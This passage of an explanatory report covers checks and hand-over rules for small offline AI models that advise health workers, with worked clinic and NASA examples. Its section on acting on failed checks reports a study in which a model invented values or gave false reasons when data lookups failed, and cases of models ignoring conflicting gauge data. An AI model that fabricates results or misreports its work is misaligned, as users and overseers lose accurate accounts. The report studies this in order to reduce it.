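Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried repeated sampling on four models with up to about a billion parameters, all running on one consumer computer. The method used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer, though some of the extra came from a larger model that took over uncertain questions. Mudgal measured disagreement as *semantic entropy*:

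$$H = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of samples that give answer $c$. For five samples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits when all the answers are identical to 2.32 bits when they are all different. On one multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose D when the right answer was B. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their entropy was 1.92 bits, which was above the threshold, so the answer was marked as doubtful.

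Mudgal also reports that the models' token probabilities were almost always close to 100%, for right and wrong answers alike. This is hard to reconcile with the varied samples, since a model that gives its answer a probability above 99.9% should repeat it nearly every time. The finding is therefore weak evidence against using token probabilities in small models.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently because, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, five identical wrong answers receive the same score as five identical right ones. Gemma 3 1B got between 35% and 60% of the questions wrong, depending on the set, but its answers were so consistent that semantic entropy stayed near zero. Popular misconceptions cause the same problem. On questions about them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the entropy of five samples separated right answers from wrong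 ones with an AUROC of only 0.58.

False information in the prompt can create this kind of agreement. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context led models to wrong answers, sometimes with high certainty, on questions they mostly answered correctly on their own. Using several different models doesn't remove the risk. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models that read the same false documents agreed almost completely, and 99% of their joint answers were wrong.

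Suppose the patient's cold finger produces a false oxygen reading of 88%. All five runs receive the same number, so a model with sound medical knowledge will conclude each time that she may be short of oxygen. A more capable model would probably reach this false conclusion even more consistently. Repeated sampling tests the model's reasoning, but it cannot show whether her finger was cold.

### Disagreement as a sign of a failing sensor

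A sensor fault can still cause disagreement if it makes the data hard to interpret. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents*, used such disagreement to monitor a model designed for satellites, which are often out of contact with human controllers. The model has a language component of 1.5 billion parameters and estimates how much of a thermal image shows land, water, cloud or ice. It is given six differently worded prompts for the same estimates, and the monitor measures how far its answers differ.

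One odd image proves little, so the monitor keeps a running total $S$ for each kind of surface:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.25)$$

Here $z_t$ is how many standard deviations the disagreement is above its average on clean images. Normally the total drifts back towards zero. If disagreement stays one standard deviation above average, the total grows by 0.75 per image and passes the alarm level of about 14.5 on the twentieth image.

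Mousist then added stripes or blur to the images in five increasing steps. These are some of the results, with errors in percentage points of the image area.

| Estimate | Damage | Error, clean images | Error, most damaged images | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and snow | stripes | 2.7 | 20.3 | yes |
| Land | stripes | 18.3 | 25.1 | yes |
| Clouds | stripes | 12.8 | 15.0 | no |
| Water | blur | 6.0 | 9.7 | yes |
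| Ice and snow | blur | 2.7 | 2.5 | yes |

Across all six surface types and both kinds of damage, the monitor raised eight alarms, and the error had grown in seven of them. The one false alarm was for ice under blur. The monitor also missed the growing error for clouds under stripes. The estimates for land were already off by 18 points on clean images, which the monitor did not flag because it reacts only to changes in disagreement. The test images came from just 15 scenes, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it will.

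A clinic could use a similar monitor for photographs from a phone whose lens is getting dirty. The monitor would be much less useful for the oximeter, because the text "88%" looks the same whether the finger was warm or cold.

### A library on the device

If the model lacks medical knowledge, stored reference works can supply it. Survival LLM searches about 1.5 million articles on the user's computer, including medical references, US emergency guidance and about 930,000 Wikipedia entries. It lists the source articles for each answer, and the user can open one to see the relevant passage highlighted.

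The developer tested four models on 22 questions about blackouts and first aid, and graded the answers blind. An answer counted as correct if it got the main point of official guidance right.

| Model | Computer | Right answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Mac with at least 128 GB of memory | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Mac with 32 to 96 GB | 21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Windows PC with at least 32 GB | 19 |
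| Granite 4.2 8B | Mac or PC with 16 to 31 GB | 14 |

Granite, the smallest model, gave eight wrong answers even though it had a library to consult. The scores don't show whether the search found the wrong passages or the model misread the right ones. With so few questions, Granite's true success rate could be from about 43% to 80%. The October 2026 review in Tom's Guide notes that the developer ran these tests itself, on an earlier version of the library.

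The same review warns that a model can display a source and still misinterpret it. Suppose an article gives a drug's adult dose and the assistant recommends that dose for a four-year-old. The article is real and the highlighted passage contains the number, so the answer looks well supported. The health worker would catch the mistake if she read the passage, but participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study often didn't open the links.

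Looking up a low oxygen reading in a library also won't show whether the reading is true, because an article on low oxygen fits a true reading and a false one. However, a good article on pulse oximeters would mention that cold hands can cause false readings. An assistant should therefore look up how the sensor can fail as well as what the reading might mean.

Memory limits who can use such a system. According to Tom's Guide, the developer doesn't recommend any AI model for computers with 8 GB of memory, which may only be able to search the library. For a health worker with an ordinary phone, searching the library and reading the original passage may be safer than relying on a very small model's summary, if she has time.

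### Testing the reading itself

Ordinary software can reject some false readings before the model receives them. A *range limit* rejects impossible values, such as the 25.67 hours of sleep in one day for which GPT-5 nano generated an explanation. A *rate limit* rejects impossibly fast changes. If a thermometer reading jumps from 37°C to 41°C in ten seconds, the thermometer was probably disturbed or faulty. These checks use almost no power and don't depend on the model.

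Neither limit would reject the cold-finger reading, because 88% is a possible oxygen level. A fall from 96% to 88% over five minutes could come from poor contact or a patient who is getting worse. Limits tight enough to reject such readings would also hide real emergencies. A suspicious but possible reading should therefore stay on the screen and prompt another measurement.

*Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes* (2026) simulates a temperature sensor that, once broken, gives values between −5°C and 25°C, some of them within the normal range. A separate signal shows whether the sensor is working, but the language model receives it only on request. A developer could attach that signal to every reading so that the model doesn't have to request it. Similarly, some oximeters show the strength of the pulse they detect.

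Another option is to compare sensors. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that run computer networks, proposes calculating how far several sources of evidence differ and flagging them if the difference exceeds a limit chosen on clean data. It adds that related sensors can agree and still be wrong, as two oximeters on the same cold hand would.

One of the best checks is for the health worker to count the patient's pulse at the wrist and compare it with the pulse rate that most oximeters display. If the oximeter shows 140 beats per minute and she counts 84, the sensor isn't tracking the pulse properly, and she should distrust the 88% oxygen reading too. If the two rates match, the sensor is tracking the pulse, but the oxygen reading may still be too high if the patient has dark skin. She can also count the patient's breaths.

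Asking the user can supply facts that no sensor records, such as whether the hand feels cold. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a rule for deciding when to ask, taken from a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model scores several possible actions. The developers use examples with known right answers to set a cut-off, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. By the same rule, an assistant would ask about the hand if "low oxygen" and "cold hand" both scored above the cut-off. The 90% would hold only if the clinic's patients resembled those in the examples.

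The reply is still unverified data. Zhang, Qin and Chen cite research in which people's own accounts of their exercise and sleep differed systematically from sensor measurements. A model may also follow the reply rather than the sensor, as happened in their own tests. The app should therefore record who reported that the hand was cold and keep the reply separate from the measurements.

These checks all look for false data. Software can also detect when there is too little data by testing whether the records needed for an answer exist. *Flash-Fusion* (2025), a system for asking plain-language questions about sensor data, checks that the available fields can answer a question before running any calculation. If the health worker asks whether her patient's oxygen has dropped in the past hour and the phone holds only one reading, a check like this could stop the model from inventing a trend.

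### Making the model act on a failed check

Detecting a bad reading is of little use if the model then treats it as a good one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 688 values from fictional systems, including sensors and medical records. No lookup returned a usable value, so the only correct response was to report the failure. The table shows how often the model instead stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not providing one.

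| What the lookup returned | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0% |
| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", value garbled | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had succeeded. This cut incorrect responses from 14.1% to 0.9% overall.

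That sentence probably wouldn't help with the cold finger, because nothing in the text "88%" shows that the lookup went wrong. But based on the results, developers should have the software send the model an explicit error when a range limit or a second sensor exposes a false reading. If the software passes on the number with the status "ok", the model may well use it.

Even strong models sometimes work around conflicting data. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes problems with contradictory data. On one of them, models including Claude Fable 5.1 gave the answers they would have reached by ignoring a gauge reading.

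A check can also create false reassurance. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the location evidence was impossible, and none of the eleven models tested detected the problem. Some used a verification tool that compared only the times, then treated its approval as proof that nothing was wrong. An app that has tested only whether a reading is possible should therefore label it "within the possible range", not "verified".

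For the most urgent signals, a developer can bypass the model. *UbiHearo* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a phone assistant that alerts deaf and hard-of-hearing people to sounds. Fixed rules classify a sound as a siren if at least 35% of its energy lies between 400 and 2,000 hertz and it rises and falls over time. They classify it as an alarm if at least 30% of its energy lies between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz, with repeated peaks. Sounds that pass either test trigger an alert immediately. For other sounds, two small models on the phone combine the recording with movement and location signals to suggest what to do. A Pixel 8 phone ran for 11 hours on one charge with a sound to process in every ten-second cycle.

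Five people used the assistant for three weeks, and Wu and colleagues report that 89% to 99% of its messages were appropriate, depending on the user. But participants pressed a button only when a message seemed wrong, and someone who can't hear a sound may not know that the assistant has misidentified it. In other trials, the system mistook the ding of a traffic light for an alert and a train whistle for wind.

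*SenseAgent* (2026) also limits the model's role. It recognises people's movements from motion sensors, but its language model only chooses among preset methods, and a check can override that choice. Replacing Qwen3.5 9B with the stronger GPT-5.4 reduced overrides but hardly improved accuracy. A model small enough for local hardware may therefore be enough for some tasks if conventional software does the measuring and checking.

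### Which check catches which error

The entries for repeated sampling and reworded prompts are based on the experiments above. Most of the other entries follow from how the checks work, and researchers have not yet compared all the checks on the same offline assistant.

| Check | Too little data | False data | Bad reasoning | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples of the answer | sometimes | no | yes, if the mistakes vary | a mistake that the model repeats every time |
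| Reworded prompts, tracked over time | no | only faults that make the data harder to interpret | only if it gets worse | errors present from the start |
| Stored library with visible sources | may suggest what else to measure | may explain how the sensor fails | yes, if the user reads the passage | a misread source that nobody opens |
| Test for the necessary records | yes | no | no | a record that exists but is false |
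| Range and rate limits | no | impossible values and changes | no | a believable false reading |
| Second sensor | only if it measures something different | yes, if its faults are unrelated | no | a fault that affects both sensors |
| Manual measurement | yes | yes | no | the user's own measuring mistakes |
| Question to the user | yes | sometimes | no | a mistaken or untrue reply |

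## When the assistant should hand the decision to a person or a stronger model

If the checks leave a reading in doubt, the assistant can hand the decision to a person or a stronger model. Under a hand-over rule, the assistant answers if its confidence reaches a set threshold and otherwise passes the question on. The rule helps only if the answers above the threshold are reliable enough and the recipient can deal with the other questions.

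### What rescaling can and can't repair

Shen (2026) tested such a rule in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Eleven compressed models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, ran on a MacBook Air and answered multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each question, the model wrote an answer letter and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. The study covers 25,168 predictions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each dataset to rescale the confidence figures and choose thresholds.

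The correct option originally came first in all 817 misconception questions, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options to fix this, which would have lowered that program's score to 25%.

Because small models are overconfident, a developer will usually want to rescale their confidence before setting a threshold. Shen proves that rescaling can't improve the choice of which answers to keep if it preserves their order. In the earlier example of ten patients, the assistant gave four answers at 90% confidence, four at 70% and two at 50%. Suppose the developer changes these figures to 75%, 50% and 45%. A threshold can still keep only the top four answers, the top eight or all ten, and the error rates are still 25%, 37.5% and 40%. If the health worker accepts at most 20% errors, no order-preserving rescaling will give her a usable threshold. AUROC stays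 the same too. Rescaling does make the figures more accurate, since the answers now marked 75% are right 75% of the time.

The second proof concerns *temperature scaling*, a popular method that adjusts confidence with a single number $T$. It is easiest to follow in odds, where 90% confidence is 9 to 1:

$$\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence and $\hat c$ is the rescaled one. With $T = 2$, the odds of 9 become 3, which is 75% confidence. With $T = 10$, they become about 1.25, or 55%. A root of a number above 1 is also above 1, so no value of $T$ can lower confidence from above 50% to 50% or below. If a model always states more than 50% and is right 30% of the time, its average confidence will remain more than 20 points too high after rescaling, and its ECE will remain above 20 points.

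Platt scaling, one of the baselines for SuffiCE, has an extra term $b$:

$$\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = e^{b}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{a}$$

With $a = 1/2$, odds of 9 to 1 again become 3 to 1. Setting $b$ to −1.95 also divides the odds by about 7, which gives 3 to 7, or 30%. Changing $b$ can move any figure across 50%, which temperature scaling can't do.

The difference was large for the weakest models. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its ECE was 69 points before rescaling, 26 after temperature scaling and 3 after Platt scaling. In eight of the 22 pairings of model and task, the best temperature was at the upper limit of the search, because temperature scaling can move confidence towards 50% but not past it. Shen reports that the remaining error in these cases was within one point of the theoretical minimum, but in the study's table three of the eight are 1.5 to 3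 points above it. This discrepancy doesn't affect the proof.

Even after Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B would have to hand over nearly every decision, because its confidence averages about 25% and its AUROC is only 0.52. Across the 22 pairings, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

### How many right answers make a safe threshold

A threshold can do well on test questions by luck, so Shen adds a certificate that bounds the true error rate among the answers the assistant keeps.

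Suppose that true rate is 10%. The chance of seeing 29 right answers in a row is then $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. So if a developer tests a threshold chosen in advance and all 29 answers above it are right, there is 95% assurance that the error rate is below 10%. Twenty-eight right answers would fall just short, since $0.9^{28}$ is 5.2%. In general, for $n$ retained answers with no errors, the limit $r$ solves

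$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

A single error raises the number of answers needed from 29 to 46.

Developers usually try many thresholds and keep the best, which makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good by chance. Shen corrects for this by dividing the 5% allowance among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and certifying the same 10% limit takes 57 answers, all correct. Twenty is realistic because the models used about 20 different confidence figures on average.

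At a 20% limit on errors, only three of the 22 pairings received a certificate.

| Model and task | Share of questions answered | Error rate among those answers | Error rate when answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On the science questions, the thresholds handed over very few questions, so the certificates mostly confirm that the models were good at school science. Stated confidence made much difference only on the misconception questions. On one of these, a legal question about domestic violence, Qwen gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90%. Platt scaling lowered this to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% threshold, so the rule handed the question over. Catching errors like this meant handing over more than half of all the questions.

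No pairing was certified at the 10% error limit, although Qwen2.5 14B got only about 8% of the science questions wrong. The 200 calibration questions were too few. With 20 thresholds to choose from, a model that answers all 200 can make at most eight mistakes (4%) and still be certified at 10%. To certify a model that makes mistakes 8% of the time, the developer would need roughly 1,800 questions with known answers. A model can therefore be denied a certificate because it is unsafe or because it hasn't been tested on enough questions.

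No model with 4 billion parameters or fewer received a certificate on either task. The two larger models that received one need a laptop or a very well-equipped phone to run.

### Why a certificate doesn't travel

Shen's proof assumes that the questions in use are drawn independently from the same population as the test questions. To see what happens when the population changes, Shen took thresholds meant to keep errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to the misconception questions.

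| Model | Share answered | Error rate | Share answered after rescaling | Error rate after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none answered |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the limit. Fitting a separate temperature for each task nearly solved the problem for Gemma 3 12B but did not help Llama, which still answered almost everything and was wrong half the time.

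Moving the assistant to a new clinic can change its error rate just as much. In this invented example, the assistant's answers above the threshold are wrong 1% of the time when the patient's hand is warm and 50% of the time when it is cold. At the hospital where the developer tested it, 2% of the patients with above-threshold answers have cold hands, so the error rate is about 2%. The developer has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing 57 right answers in a row there. Suppose this happens and the assistant earns the certificate. At a mountain clinic where 30% of such patients have cold hands, the error rate is about 16%, which exceeds the 10% limit even though the model, threshold and certificate are the same. A different brand of oximeter could have a similar effect, as poor light did with the thresholds Ferdous set on clear photographs.

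Test readings from a single clinic may not be independent. If all 57 come from one working oximeter, they show very little about how the assistant will perform when a sensor sticks. A developer who wants the certificate to cover sensor faults has to include many sensors in the test.

A program can also have a low overall error rate while making the errors that matter most. In the invented clinic where 5% of unwell patients are having an emergency, a program that told everyone they were safe would miss every emergency but be wrong only 5% of the time. With enough test cases, it would be certified at a 10% error limit. The developer should certify the answers for emergencies separately. Even if the program makes no errors and the developer tests only one threshold, that takes 29 confirmed emergencies, or about 580 unwell patients at this clinic.

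### Passing the question to a larger model

If the clinic has a connection for part of the day, the assistant can send the questions it is unsure about to a larger model. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence signals for deciding which questions to send. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 14 question sets, with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini as the larger model.

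Stated confidence was a poor guide, whether the model gave it with its answer or in reply to a second prompt. The best signals were token probabilities averaged over the whole answer and *probes*, small programs trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. *Routing Without Training* (2026) finds that agreement among repeated answers is also a better signal than stated confidence, and that easy questions need only a few repeated answers.

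If a small model's confidence reliably indicates which of its answers are correct, it can keep the questions it handles well and pass on the rest. On the fifth of common-sense questions where Danube 3.1 4B was most confident, it was almost as accurate as GPT-4o mini. *Intern-Decision* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answered 82 of 111 hard questions correctly alone. When it passed the 42 questions it was least confident about to a larger model, the pair got 97 right, compared with 99 for the larger model alone. Passing on 42 random questions would give about 88 on average, so choosing them by confidence accounted for over half of the gain.

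Chuang and colleagues seem to contradict Shen about new questions. They set thresholds using 13 of their question sets and found that these worked nearly as well on the remaining one as thresholds set on it directly. They attribute this to a model's confidence figures having much the same distribution whatever the subject. This similarity helps predict how many questions the assistant will hand off, which is useful when a link is slow or expensive, but it is little help in predicting how many of the answers the assistant keeps are wrong. In the worst case in Shen's test, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence stayed high when the questions became harder, so it kept answering and its error rate rose.

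An assistant that carries out a task in several steps can hand over just the difficult ones. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested this with a small model on 100 simulated office tasks, such as finding a meeting and moving it. A small program estimated the chance that each action the model proposed would fail, using token probabilities, agreement between samples, the format of the command and earlier errors. The model could act only if that chance was low enough, and the limit was stricter for changing or deleting anything.

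| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed | Actions by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B alone | 48% | 0% |
| Larger model takes random steps | 60% | 30% |
| Larger model takes whole tasks | 57% | 30% |
| Larger model takes doubtful steps | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 82% | 100% |

The rule clearly beat the small model alone. Its nine-point lead over random steps could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8 points. A good local model also left little room for improvement. In a separate test of single steps, Qwen2.5 3B succeeded 88.5% of the time and the 7B model 92.3%.

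The larger model can run locally instead of in the cloud. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) proposes using a second local model, such as Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, for questions on which a smaller model's answers disagree. This worked for some pairs of models but not for Gemma 3 1B and 4B, where none of the methods improved on the baseline.

None of these tests involved sensor data. A larger model can correct bad reasoning, but it gets the same reading from the same cold finger and can't touch the patient's hand to check. When the evidence is in doubt, it is usually better to hand the decision to the person next to the patient, even if she knows far less medicine.

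### NASA's medical assistant

Spaceflight is an extreme version of the clinic's problem. In *Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Datascope*, Lemery, Lehnhardt and colleagues (2024) explain that NASA expects medical decisions to move gradually from Earth to the crew as missions travel farther. They propose an AI system that the *crew medical officer*, the astronaut responsible for health care on board, could consult when help from the ground would come too late. A message to Mars and its reply can take up to 44 minutes, according to *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, an account by Ejenta, a NASA partner company.

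In 2024, Lemery and colleagues considered AI systems too unreliable for long space missions. NASA and Google have since built a prototype, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, in which separate language-model agents take the patient's history, guide the physical examination, list possible diagnoses and propose a plan of care. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with a 24-billion-parameter one so that the system could run without a link to Earth. The computer is portable but contains a data-centre graphics card, so the system is much larger than anything a health worker could run on a phone.

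NASA's team tested the assistant with a type of exam used for medical students, in which examiners watch a simulated consultation and mark it against a checklist. A volunteer played the crew medical officer. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from three evaluators on three cases: 74% for pain in the side, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury. The assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had trouble with complex cases, according to the abstract. In an earlier round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (78.5%) and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (75%) scored similarly.

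These scores are the share of checklist points earned, so a score of 88% doesn't mean the assistant's advice is right 88% of the time. Three cases are also too few to support Garcia and colleagues' conclusion that models of modest size give accurate answers "without hallucinations". By Shen's method, even three flawless answers would show only that the error rate is below 63%.

Later tests brought the system closer to real conditions. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) describes a simulated mission in which the assistant worked with a handheld ultrasound scanner. In 2026, NASA researchers also ran the assistant fully offline, on a ground-based copy of a computer aboard the International Space Station. Red Hat, whose software runs the models, describes the set-up but gives no accuracy results. The next step is a demonstration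 to NASA's leadership.

### What the person in charge can add

NASA's documents leave the decision with a person. Garcia and colleagues have the crew medical officer decide independently and take responsibility during a complete communications blackout, when mission control is uninformed and can't advise. According to TechRadar's *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions*, Google and NASA are developing a robot that could fetch medical equipment, but humans would still supervise diagnosis and treatment.

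The responsible officer may not be able to judge the advice. NASA requires crew medical officers to have medical training, but those who aren't doctors have typically received 40 to 70 hours. NASA's health standard also calls for a physician on planetary missions, which should help on the way to Mars. But Ejenta points out that the medical officer may be the patient, and the decision would then fall to a crewmate with less training.

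Such a crewmate may have little basis for rejecting a diagnosis. In the trivia tournament described earlier, teams that had no answer, or had little confidence in their own, adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. If the assistant hands over a question with its best guess, she may accept the guess, and the hand-over then does little to protect the patient. Leaving out the guess would encourage her to think for herself, but it could deprive her of good advice.

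It would be more useful to ask the health worker for something she can provide. In a demonstration at Johnson Space Center, NASA's assistant guided a person acting as crew medical officer through an ultrasound examination to find out whether a kidney stone was causing the patient's pain. The person only had to follow instructions and move the scanner, without knowing how to diagnose a kidney stone. In the clinic, the assistant could similarly ask the health worker to warm the patient's hand and count the patient's breaths. With this better evidence, the assistant may no longer need to hand the question over.

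NASA's published accounts contain no confidence figures for the assistant and no threshold below which it should decline to advise. They also don't compare medical officers who use it with those who work alone, which would show how much it helps.

### When the alternative is no help

A high threshold seems cautious, but it has a cost that depends on who receives the questions. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, include this cost in a rule for models that have no larger model to turn to. They choose thresholds that minimise

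$$\text{wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{seconds of waiting} + \mu \times \text{hand-overs}$$

with each term averaged over all questions. The developer sets $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which price a second of waiting and a hand-over in units of one wrong answer. Leaving waiting time aside, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right costs $1 - p$ on average, and a hand-over costs $\mu$. The assistant should therefore hand over when $p$ is below $1 - \mu$. If a hand-over is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 80%.

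The penalty for deferring, $\mu$, should depend on the person. If she would answer correctly with probability $h$, and asking her takes time and attention worth $w$, then $\mu = (1 - h) + w$, and the assistant should defer when its confidence is below $h - w$. The threshold is therefore lower when the person knows less.

In this invented example, the assistant gets 100 questions. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 90% on 40 of them, 70% on another 40 and 50% on the last 20. A doctor on the phone would get 95% right, and the health worker alone would get 60% right. The table does not include the downsides of asking.

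| The assistant answers | Hand-overs | Right decisions if a doctor takes the rest | Right decisions if the health worker takes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| at 60% confidence or more | 20 | 83 | 76 |
| at 80% confidence or more | 60 | 93 | 72 |
| nothing | 100 | 95 | 60 |

The 80% threshold prevents 19 mistakes when a doctor is available, but when the health worker is alone, it leads to two more mistakes than having no threshold. An assistant set up for a hospital could do harm in a clinic where nobody is on call, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated. A device with an intermittent connection would need a high threshold for when the health worker can reach a doctor and a lower one for when they can't.

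Shen argues that a model should by default return high-stakes decisions to a human. That holds for the doctor in this example, but for the health worker it depends on the question. She may answer 60% of medical knowledge questions correctly and can almost always tell whether a hand is cold. A developer should estimate her accuracy on both kinds of question, which no study described here has done. Shen counted the questions that each model would pass to a human, and Alkiek and colleagues assigned a fixed penalty to each hand-over, but neither study had a person answer the questions handed over.

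Before handing over a question, the assistant can also spend more time on it. Alkiek and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 4B so that its internal state predicts whether an answer will be right, both before and after the model writes it. The model answers directly when a direct answer seems likely to be right, and otherwise reasons at length. On medical exam questions with hand-over off, direct answers were right 78.8% of the time and took 10 seconds, while reasoning about every question raised accuracy to 86.2% and took 81 seconds. Choosing between the two reached 85.7% in 33 seconds. Those times are for a data-centre graphics card, so a phone would probably take much longer. With hand-over on, the signal usually left fewer wrong answers than standard confidence measures did for the same number of hand-overs. Like Shen's certificate, it needs training and test questions that resemble the ones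 in use.

For the most urgent decisions, the assistant may not need to settle the question before recommending what to do. If the health worker considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, sending the patient is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 10%. In the clinic example, the chance is 25% after one low reading. The assistant can't say with any confidence whether this patient is in danger, but it can recommend the transfer and explain why. If the follow-up checks are normal, the chance falls to about 5%, and the patient can stay at the clinic under observation.
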